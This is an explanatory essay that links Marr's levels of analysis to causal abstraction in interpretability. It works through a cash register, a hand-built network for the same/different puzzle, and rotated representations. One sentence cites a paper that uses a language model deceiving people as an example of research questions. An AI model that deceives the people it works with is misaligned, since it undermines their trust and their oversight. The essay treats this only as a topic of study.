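# Marr's Three Levels and Causal Abstraction in Trained Neural Networks

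## Marr's three levels and what is known about a trained network

Marr's levels of analysis are three kinds of question about a system that processes information, such as a brain, a cash register or a computer program. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns the representations the system uses and the procedure that turns input into output. The implementational level concerns how a physical device realizes the representations and the procedure. The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) gave the scheme its best-known form in his book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982.

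Researchers who study artificial neural networks have since adopted the scheme. Those in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer a trained network into an algorithm that a person can follow. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places such algorithms at Marr's algorithmic level. The paper also sets out a theory of causal abstraction, a mathematical account of when a simple causal model (a few variables and the rules that connect them) correctly describes a more complicated one. The theory can be used to test whether a network runs a given algorithm, which Marr left informal. How much of his scheme the theory captures depends first on what he meant by each level.

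### What recordings from single neurons left out

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) presents the levels as the answer to a failure in the study of the brain. Better amplifiers had allowed physiologists to record from single nerve cells, and the early results were spectacular. In 1953 Horace Barlow described a type of cell in the frog's retina that fires most vigorously when something like a small black disc moves rapidly back and forth in front of it. An intact frog that sees the same disc will often turn towards it, jump and snap, so the cells looked like bug detectors. By 1972 Barlow was claiming that a description of how each nerve cell responds to other cells and influences them is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

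Marr had shared the enthusiasm. In 1969 he published a theory that the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, is a memory for motor skills in which each of some 15 million cells can learn over 200 patterns. But in the 1970s researchers made no discoveries to match those of the previous two decades. Marr's own theory disappointed him too because, even if it was true, no one could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm.

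Marr went on to apply the standard implicit in that complaint. If a physiologist found a cell that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, the finding would show that the cell exists, but not why a visual system should contain it or how it could be built from the outputs of simpler cells. Physiologists had reported cells that respond to hands, but those findings didn't enable anyone to write a program that detects hands. Marr concluded that recordings describe what cells do without explaining it.

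The missing piece was an analysis of the task. Marr's example of such an analysis was Edwin Land and John McCann's theory of color vision. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the illumination, so a visual system has to separate the two to perceive the surface's color. Land and McCann relied on the fact that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene, while reflectance often changes sharply at the edge of an object. Filtering out the gradual changes therefore isolates the changes that belong to the surfaces. Marr no longer believed that human color vision works this way, but he still valued the theory because it specifies what the system has to compute and which physical assumption makes the computation possible. It treats neurons only as one way of carrying out that computation. Marr compared explaining perception from neurons alone to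 explaining how birds fly from their feathers alone, since no one can see why a feather has its shape without some knowledge of aerodynamics.

### The cash register

Marr explained the three levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7. The order and grouping of the numbers don't affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that gives zero when added to it. These abstract properties hold no matter how one writes the numbers or carries out the sum.

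The other half of the computational level is the reason why a register should add prices and not, say, multiply them. Marr found it in what shoppers regard as a fair bill:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with an item costs the same as buying the item.
- The order in which the goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect the total.
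- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Each rule matches a property of addition, but strictly speaking the four rules together do not define it, though Marr took it as a theorem that they do. Addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, also obeys all four, as would a register that rolled over to zero at some fixed sum. A further rule, that replacing an item with a more expensive one must always raise the bill, excludes the clock. The gap does little harm to Marr's style of argument, which uses requirements from outside the machine to identify the function the machine ought to compute. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, observe that most commentators have addressed only the "what" and neglected this "why".

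The algorithmic level begins with the choice of a representation. Marr defined a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. The number thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The Arabic form makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary form shows how it breaks down into powers of two. Each choice makes other information harder to recover. A reader can see at once whether an Arabic numeral is a power of ten, but has to work out whether it is a power of two. The choice also affects how easily one can work with the numbers, since multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic or binary notation.

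After choosing a representation, one needs a procedure that works on it. The usual procedure for adding Arabic numerals starts with the rightmost digits and carries. To add 37 and 25, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes the 2, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, for a total of 62.

The implementational level describes what carries the digits and the steps, such as the wires and transistors in an electronic register or the brain, pencil and paper of a child doing homework. The accounts at all three levels describe the same machine. Bechtel and Shagrir stress that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, which differ from levels of organization, in which a whole stands above its parts. A register stands above its drawer and gears in that sense, but the theory of addition is not a larger whole that contains them.

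### Loose coupling

Marr started with four levels. In their 1976 memo *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio separated the level at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms from the level at which hardware realizes those mechanisms. They called all four levels "nearly independent". They argued that the problem to be solved determines the nature of the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. By 1982 Marr had three levels, which he described as "coupled, but only loosely".

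The levels are only loosely linked, in both directions. Going down from the computational level, many algorithms can compute the same function. A machine could also add 37 and 25 by starting at 37 and counting up by one, twenty-five times. It would be slower than the machine that carries and would never hold a carried digit, but it would give the same total for every pair of numbers. The two machines therefore have the same input-output function, which is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, without the steps in between. In Marr's own research, he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm in 1976 for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, gave it up as an account of the brain, and proposed another in 1979, while keeping the same computational theory.

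The same algorithm can run on many different physical devices. A child and a cash register may both add from right to left and carry. Marr also gave the example of a standard procedure for playing tic-tac-toe without ever losing, which W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman implemented in Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

The levels are only loosely coupled, but they still influence each other somewhat. A conventional computer has roughly as many connections as switching elements, whereas a brain, by Marr's figure, has about ten thousand connections for every nerve cell. A parallel algorithm therefore suits a brain better than a conventional chip. But each level also raises its own issues, and Marr thought that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two levels. The afterimage seen after looking at a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. The explanation of the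 Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, probably involves a neural circuit with two stable states, but it would be unsatisfying without the fact that the drawing has two equally plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

### What a trained network consists of

An artificial neural network is a large arithmetic expression, which its builders divide into small units called neurons. A neuron receives some numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, for inputs x₁ to xₙ,

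a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1, and a constant of −1, such a neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it computes "and". Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The weights, including the constants, stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. In a trained network, the weights and activations together make up the implementational level.

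Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training starts from random values and a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the network's outputs are on example data. Calculus gives the gradient, which specifies for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight).

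Training applies gradient descent many times on fresh examples, using a loss function that scores only the network's outputs. In ordinary training, the loss function does not reward one internal procedure over another that gives the same answers.

Much of the research on the insides of networks concerns the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, which consist of neurons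 like the one above, work on each position separately. A last step converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training mostly consists of adjusting the weights so that the network predicts the next token in large amounts of text.

Between input and output, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, in which every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. It may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

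The stream's individual entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotates the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. In two dimensions, for example, a rotation can turn the vector (3, 4) into (5, 0), so that a quantity spread over two entries now sits in one. A researcher looking for a meaningful quantity in the stream therefore cannot assume that it has its own entry, and may have to look for a direction that mixes many entries. Individual neurons are not dependable units either, for reasons that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its lessons on interpretability. Barlow hoped to understand a nervous system cell by cell, and that approach would face the same problem here.

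### Complete access and the missing algorithm

A neuroscientist can record from only a small part of a brain and can disturb it only crudely. In a neural network, as Geiger and colleagues note, an experimenter can measure and change every variable with perfect precision. The weights and the input determine every activation and output, so in an obvious sense all the low-level causal facts are already known.

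Language models have capabilities that nobody predicted from their objective, data and architecture, even though Keller and Eisenmann find that each of Marr's levels seems to be in order for these models. Engineers understand the hardware, the transformer's software specifies the matrix multiplications that turn input into output, and the developers chose the training objective. This knowledge falls short partly because the software is the same whatever the weights are. Two models of identical shape, one trained to add and the other to play chess, run the same sequence of matrix multiplications. The difference between how one adds and how the other picks a move is in the weights, which have no comments or variable names.

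Complete access to a machine is not enough to understand it, even when people designed it. Marr had remarked that someone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to discern what a given element was doing. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a similar experiment on a simulation of the chip used in early Atari and Apple machines. They knew the position and connections of all 3,510 transistors, and they treated three video games as the chip's behaviors. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors serve simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that different games happen to need at different moments, so it would be a mistake to treat them as specific to one game. The result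 counts against particular methods borrowed from neuroscience, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they might have learned more from the removals if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They did know what a correct account of the chip would look like, because engineers had already written one.

No such account exists for a trained network, and a short one may not be possible. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast the fewer than 100 lines of code that define an image-recognition network with the millions of weights it has after training. Tic-tac-toe can be played in 255,168 ways, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly compact set of rules for evaluating positions in Go. Although they grant that researchers may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained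 networks, Lillicrap and Kording suspect that most of what a capable network has learned resembles Go, because it reflects a world full of detail that cannot be compressed. For some networks, then, the question "which algorithm does the network run?" may have no answer that a person could use.

The difficulty arises even for tasks that short algorithms can solve. Suppose a network has learned to add two-digit numbers without error. Carrying and counting up both fit its input-output function. A researcher can read its activations on 37 + 25, perhaps thousands of numbers, but none of them is labelled "carried digit". The researcher might propose that a direction in one layer holds the carry, and a colleague might find another direction that tracks the same quantity, or a way to read the activations as a counter. With a cash register, the engineer's drawings would decide between these proposals.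 Marr says only that the child and the register "may be using the same algorithm", and his chapter gives no rule for deciding when a physical system is using an algorithm.

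## Causal abstraction: when an algorithm correctly describes a network

Philosophers had already looked for the rule that Marr left out. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system performs a computation if we can map its states, in order, onto the states of the computation. Such mappings turned out to be too easy to find. A rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of states, and someone could label them afterwards as the steps of adding 37 and 25. But the labels cover only that one series, so we can't use them to work out what the rock would have done with 38 and 25. Putnam himself and John Searle later raised objections of this kind. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must correspond to parts of the computation and affect one another in the same pattern. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard,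 2025) builds on this reply by using causal abstraction to define when two patterns of cause and effect match.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values and a mechanism, a rule that determines its value from the values of certain other variables. A puzzle that David Premack introduced in 1983 to study abstract thought in animals can serve as an example. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, is also the relation within the second. The answer is yes for two circles next to two stars, since both pairs match, and for a circle and a star next to a square and a triangle, since neither pair matches. The answer is no for two circles next to a square and a triangle. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees can solve the puzzle, but only with explicit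 symbolic help.

Suppose that each object is simply a 0 or a 1, so that a problem consists of four inputs, A₁ to A₄. Three equality gates are enough to solve it. An equality gate (engineers call it XNOR) outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. If square brackets stand for 1 when the statement inside them is true and 0 when it is false, the mechanisms are:

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂]

B₂ = [A₃ = A₄]

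C = [B₁ = B₂]

B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and C is the answer. The inputs depend on no other variables, so their mechanisms are constants, set to 0 by default. Running the model means computing the value of every variable in order, starting from the inputs. Run(M) denotes the complete list of values that results from running a model M. When all four inputs are 0, B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. Loops would complicate this procedure, but neither the circuit nor an ordinary feed-forward network has any.

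A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. Giving the circuit an input is one, because it overrides the default zeros, but interventions on later variables are more informative. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. Holding B₂ at 1 changes C to 1, while A₃ and A₄ still differ. The intervention cuts B₂ off from its causes but not from its effects, so it can put the circuit into a combination of values that no input would produce.

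The same operation distinguishes the two adding machines described earlier. If we hold the carried digit at 0 in a register that adds 37 and 25 by carrying, the total is 52 instead of 62. A machine that counts up from 37 has no carried digit to hold. We can treat almost any program as a causal model once we choose its variables. For a Turing machine, the simple tape-reading device that Alan Turing used to analyze computation, each cell of the tape at each moment can be a variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that every computational explanation relies, at least implicitly, on some such choice.

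### When two causal models agree

Let L be a detailed, low-level model, such as a network with all its activations, and H a simple, high-level one, such as the circuit. Comparing them takes two maps. The map τ turns a complete setting of L's variables into a setting of H's variables. The map ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

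τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the detailed model after intervention i. On the left side, we intervene on the detailed model, run it, and convert the result into high-level terms. On the right side, we convert the intervention first, apply it to the simple model, and run that model. Both sides must give the same values. If they do, the simple model correctly predicts what happens in the detailed model and what would happen under each of the interventions.

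Both maps may be partial, so some low-level settings and interventions may have no high-level counterpart. They must also be surjective, so that every high-level setting and every high-level intervention under consideration is the counterpart of something in L. This prevents the algorithm from having states that correspond to nothing in the network. Finally, ω must preserve the order of interventions. If one low-level intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their counterparts.

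Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extended the idea from hard interventions to a wider class of operations on mechanisms. For example, holding the tens digit of a register's total at 4 turns 62 into 42 and 87 into 47. This does not fix the total at one value, because the result depends on what the total would otherwise have been, but it behaves exactly like a hard intervention on a variable called "tens digit". Geiger and colleagues use two properties of hard interventions to decide which collections of operations behave this way. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on the same variable cancels an earlier one. Flipping a variable between 0 and 1 lacks the second property, because flipping twice restores the original value instead of having the same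 effect as flipping once. A collection that behaves like the hard interventions on some set of variables is called an intervention algebra, and the extended form of exact transformation requires one at each level.

How much an exact transformation establishes depends on which variables H contains and which interventions ω covers. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, note that a causal model with two variables, an input that causes an output, can represent any input-output behavior. If H is such a model for addition, it is an exact transformation of both the carrying machine and the counting machine. We can distinguish the machines only if H has variables between input and output and ω covers interventions on them.

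### Grouping neurons

Exact transformation puts few limits on τ. A high-level variable could depend on everything in the network at once, and then it would not correspond to any part of it. Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation that ties each variable of the algorithm to its own part of the network. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it in 2019, although the underlying idea goes back at least to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. The construction has four steps:

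1. Give each high-level variable a group of low-level variables. Groups may not be empty or overlap, but some low-level variables may be left out of all of them.
2. For each group, map the joint values of its members to values of the high-level variable.
3. Use these maps to define τ and ω. Setting all the members of a group counts as setting the high-level variable to the corresponding value.
4. Check that H is an exact transformation of L under this τ and ω.

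The groups and their maps together make up an alignment map, which specifies which states of the network count as which values of the algorithm's variables. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI to human values.)

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the construction with a network that they built by hand to solve the pairs puzzle. It has thirteen variables: four inputs X₁ to X₄, a first hidden layer U₁ to U₄, a second hidden layer V₁ to V₄, and an output Y. Its units use ReLU, the function that replaces negative sums with zero. Written out, the first hidden layer is

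U₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂), U₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁)

U₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄), U₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃),

the second is

V₁ = ReLU(U₁ + U₂ − U₃ − U₄), V₂ = ReLU(U₃ + U₄ − U₁ − U₂)

V₃ = ReLU(U₁ + U₂), V₄ = ReLU(U₃ + U₄),

and the output is

Y = ReLU(V₁ + V₂ − 0.99V₃ − 0.99V₄).

An output of 0 means yes, and anything above 0 means no. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches. U₁ is 1 and the other first-layer units are 0. That makes V₁ and V₃ equal to 1 and V₂ and V₄ equal to 0, so the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. The table below shows this calculation for four inputs, one for each combination of matching and differing pairs.

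| Input X₁–X₄ | U₁–U₄ | V₁–V₄ | Sum before the last ReLU | Y | Answer | Circuit's B₁, B₂, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes | 0, 0, 1 |

Some copies of the paper give the last two output weights as 0.99 without the minus signs, but the example then fails, because two differing pairs produce 1.98 when the answer should be yes. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, from which this one is simplified, subtracts the corresponding terms. The subtraction is necessary because that network represents shapes by arbitrary numbers, so two pairs can both differ but by different amounts. For example, with the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 3), V₁ +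 V₂ is 2, which on its own would mean no. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 gives −1.96, which correctly means yes.

The alignment between the circuit and the network pairs each A with the corresponding X, and C with Y. It pairs B₁ with the group {U₁, U₂} and B₂ with {U₃, U₄}. The second hidden layer belongs to no group. The map for B₁ gives 1 if U₁ and U₂ are equal and 0 if they differ, and the map for B₂ does the same with U₃ and U₄. The map for C gives 1 if Y is 0 or less.

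The table shows that these maps give the right values in ordinary runs, but the definition also covers interventions. For the earlier input (1, 0, 1, 1), B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0. Holding B₂ at 0 in the circuit changes C to 1. The matching intervention in the network sets U₃ to 1 and U₄ to 0, the values they would have if the second pair were (1, 0). V₁ and V₂ are then 0, V₃ and V₄ are 1, and the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, so Y is 0 and C is 1, as in the circuit. Setting U₃ to 0 and U₄ to 1 gives the same result. Interventions like these, which use values from another input, are called interchange interventions and are the standard experiment in this field.

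On real inputs, each pair of first-layer units is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its sum is 0 or 1. The rest of the network depends only on these two sums. Y is 0 if they are equal and 0.01 if they differ. All nine ways of setting the two pairs therefore agree with the circuit, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network.

The result depends on restricting the argument to values that real inputs produce. Suppose an experimenter forces U₁ and U₂ to 1 while U₃ and U₄ are 0. The members of each group are equal, so if the map for B₁ applied here, B₁ and B₂ would both be 1, and C should be 1 too. But the network computes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. U₁ and U₂ are never both positive in an ordinary run, and the map for B₁ is undefined for such values. Beckers and Halpern required maps to cover every possible value, but Geiger and colleagues dropped that requirement.

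No map that covered every value would work in this example. Suppose U₁ is 1,000 and U₂ is 0. If the second pair matches, Y is 10 and the answer is no, so B₁ would have to be 0. If the second pair differs, Y is 8.01 and the answer is still no, so B₁ would have to be 1. A map can't give B₁ both values for the same U₁ and U₂. The circuit correctly describes the network in the states that its inputs can produce, including new combinations of those states, but it can't be used to predict what the network does when someone pushes it far outside that range.

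Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment of this kind combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. In the example, we drop the second hidden layer, merge U₁ and U₂ into one variable, and treat its values (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the single value "different". The network distinguishes a pair whose first object is the 1 from a pair whose second object is the 1, but its answer is the same for both. Merging values follows a point about explanation that Geiger and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

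### Why trained networks need a rotation first

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of their network so that grouping would work. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. Neural network researchers found in the 1980s that gradient descent tends to produce overlapping encodings.

A small model from *Causal Abstraction* illustrates the problem. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Two hidden units hold the inputs, but in a coordinate system that is tilted by 20 degrees. Rounded to two decimals,

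P₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

P₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the output is 1 when 1.28P₁ + 0.60P₂ equals 2. The four possible inputs give these activations:

| x₁, x₂ | P₁ | P₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

The obvious algorithm has one variable for each input bit and combines the two with "and", but interventions rule out every way of assigning P₁ and P₂ to those variables. A researcher who only reads activations could conclude that P₁ holds the first bit and P₂ the second, because P₁ is above 0.9 exactly when x₁ is 1, and P₂ is above 0.5 exactly when x₂ is 1. A test is to run the model on (0, 1) with P₁ replaced by 1.28, its value on (1, 1). If P₁ held the first bit, both bits would now be 1 and the output should be 1. But the weighted sum is 1.28 × 1.28 + 0.60 × 0.94, or about 2.20, so the output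 is 0. The reverse assignment also fails, because giving P₂ its value from (1, 1) in the same run produces a sum of only about 0.80. With two units and two bits, no other assignments are possible.

The algorithm is nevertheless there, and one can find it by rotating the activations back by 20 degrees. Define two new variables:

Q₁ = 0.94P₁ − 0.34P₂

Q₂ = 0.34P₁ + 0.94P₂.

Apart from rounding, Q₁ always equals x₁ and Q₂ always equals x₂. To set Q₁ to 1 during the run on (0, 1), the experimenter has to change both units, from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60). The output is then correctly 1.

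A translation is any reversible change of variables, such as a rotation. Because it is reversible, it loses no information about the system. It also determines the new model's mechanisms, which convert the new values into old ones, apply the old mechanisms, and convert the result back. Geiger and colleagues prove that the new model is always an exact transformation of the original. Every hard intervention on a new variable corresponds to some operation on the old ones, although that operation may involve many neurons at once.

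In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the equality-gate circuit in a network trained on the pairs puzzle. They found the circuit's variables by rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer, but they found no grouping of neurons that made the circuit a constructive abstraction of the network. Their method, distributed alignment search, finds the rotation by gradient descent, whereas earlier methods had to search through possible groupings by brute force.

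That result concerns a task with an obvious algorithm, which researchers could propose in advance. Geiger, Harding and Icard list many studies that also use linear maps, which include rotations, to look for causal variables in language models, on subjects from arithmetic to factual recall. Those studies assume that a linear map can reveal any causal structure in the model. A rotation is not always necessary. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers have known since 2015 that a single neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information. But other neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a definition limited to groups of neurons would miss algorithms like the one in the tilted model.

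A learned system may also match an algorithm on nearly every intervention but fail on a few, so approximate versions of the theory replace the yes-or-no condition with a score. To compute it, one chooses a probability for each intervention, a measure of how far apart the two sides of the equation are, and a way to summarize the results, such as an average. *Causal Abstraction* compares ordinary addition with a simpler model that adds only multiples of ten. For 37 and 25, ordinary addition gives 62, which rounds down to 60, while the simpler model adds 30 and 20 to get 50. The simpler model is off by 10 whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so its average error is 4.5. For neural networks, the usual score is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

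### Implementing an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation and grouping into one relation. H is an abstraction-under-translation of L if some permitted translation turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. This means first redescribing the network's activations in new variables without losing information, then grouping those variables and ignoring details the algorithm doesn't use.

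Whether the relation holds can depend on which translations one permits. The tilted model counts as running the obvious algorithm if rotations are permitted, but not if every variable must be left as it is, in which case the researcher can only group neurons. Permitting every reversible function admits much stranger cases. For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the pairs puzzle with two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and nothing else in the circuit depends on it. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂.

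This circuit has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but we can define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as [D₁ = D₂]. The change is reversible because D₂ equals [B₁ = B₂]. In the new variables, the second circuit becomes exactly the circuit of three equality gates, but the interventions are more complicated. Holding B₁ at 1 requires holding D₁ at 1 and replacing the mechanism of D₂ with one that checks only whether A₃ equals A₄, whereas setting Q₁ in the tilted model only required changing two activations. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on translations, so the choice of limit matters a great deal.

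Under the proposed definition, a system implements an algorithm if and only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system, relative to a suitable class of permitted translations. The definition relates one causal model to another, so anyone who claims that a brain or a cash register implements an algorithm first has to supply a causal model of that system. For a trained network, the architecture and weights already provide one. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not specify which translations are suitable, and they expect the answer to vary with the task and the kind of system.

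## Proposals that causal abstraction makes Marr's levels precise

The definition of implementation covers only the relation between an algorithm and the system that runs it. Marr's scheme has three levels and includes a claim about how loosely each depends on the others. Several researchers have connected causal abstraction with the scheme, but they claim different things. The strongest idea, that a single mathematical ordering contains all three levels, is a reconstruction from their work.

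### What researchers have claimed

Geiger and colleagues compare interpretability with the study of the mind. At the extremes, a scientist can describe a mind by its biochemistry or its observable behavior, and a network by its weights and activation functions or its input-output function. Between these extremes are the processes that turn input into output, which Geiger and colleagues identify with Marr's algorithmic level. They want to keep researchers from explaining these processes with just-so stories, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with what happens inside the network. They offer causal abstraction as a common language for stating and comparing explanations of these processes. This is a claim about the methods and concepts of interpretability, and they don't use the theory to define Marr's levels when they introduce them.

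Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Marr for a different point, that people describe computations at varying levels of detail. One of their examples is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, which programmers can carry out in many ways. Adam, a popular version, uses a particular schedule for updating the weights. A program that runs Adam also needs a specific learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. All three descriptions are of a procedure, so all three would belong to Marr's algorithmic level. The example shows that one of his levels can include many degrees of detail, but not that the levels themselves are degrees of detail.

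*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies Marr's levels with less mathematics. Its example is factual recall, such as a language model completing "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the task is to fill in the missing part of a triple of subject, relation and attribute. The setting explains why the model should do this; a chatbot's users, for example, expect true answers. At the algorithmic level, one candidate algorithm raises the scores of attributes associated with France and of those associated with capitals, combines the scores, and picks the attribute with the highest score. At the implementational level, the feed-forward layers may carry out this algorithm.

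Vilas and colleagues also revive the extra level that Marr and Poggio included in 1976 and Marr had dropped by 1982. They use it to describe the primitive operations that make up a system's algorithms. For factual recall, the primitive they propose is a key-value memory, in which each key detects a pattern and its value supplies the associated information. They note that an algorithm can be written as a causal model, and they give causal abstraction the limited role of evaluating how well an algorithmic description fits data from the implementation. They think researchers still need a more general framework for developing and refining such descriptions.

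In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue that without interpretability, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially. Its internal vectors count as representations and the whole calculation from input to output counts as the algorithm, but this is true of every network. They divide the work of interpretability into finding out what the representations stand for and finding out which operations the network performs on them. In their account, causal abstraction could unite the two, because the variables of a causal model can serve as representations and the links between them as operations. This comes close to a formal version of Marr's algorithmic level, which also pairs representations with a procedure. Davies and Khakzar cautioned that studies up to then had either used toy models and tasks or intervened in only one layer, and so had not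 shown how a large model transforms its representations from layer to layer.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the levels to sort research questions. Its example is a language model that deceives people. At the computational level, the questions are what function the deception serves and what counts as success. At the algorithmic level, they are how the model represents the true state of the world and combines this with an intention to deceive. At the implementational level, the question is which layers, units or attention heads are involved. The paper finds that most research has concentrated on implementation and that the computational level remains relatively unexplored.

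*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places faithfulness, the fit between an explanation and a network, at the algorithmic level. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer, not just its outputs, closely match the network's on a given range of inputs. Causal abstraction is stricter in that it also requires a match under interventions, but more lenient in that it lets an algorithm skip a layer. For example, the circuit of three equality gates skips the second hidden layer of the hand-built network.

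### Three operations that lead upward

The reconstruction puts a network at the bottom and all the causal models that abstract it above. One model is higher than another if it is a constructive abstraction of the other. This ordering is transitive, since an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction of the original. The model at the top has only inputs and outputs. The bottom would then be Marr's implementational level, the middle his algorithmic level, and the top at least part of his computational level. For trained networks, one may have to rotate the activations first, but the hand-built network needs no rotation.

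The three operations that make up every alignment map lead from the network to the circuit one step at a time:

1. **Dropping variables.** We remove V₁ to V₄ and connect the first hidden layer directly to the output. Writing S for U₁ + U₂ and T for U₃ + U₄, the output's mechanism becomes Y = ReLU(|S − T| − 0.99(S + T)). The model now has nine variables instead of thirteen.
2. **Merging variables.** U₁ and U₂ become one variable whose value is the pair (U₁, U₂), and U₃ and U₄ become another. Seven variables remain. The pairs still hold all the numbers, but the model no longer covers an experiment that changes U₁ and leaves U₂ alone.
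3. **Merging values.** We relabel the pair (0, 0) as "same" and treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the single value "different". We also relabel the output 0 as "yes" and 0.01 as "no".

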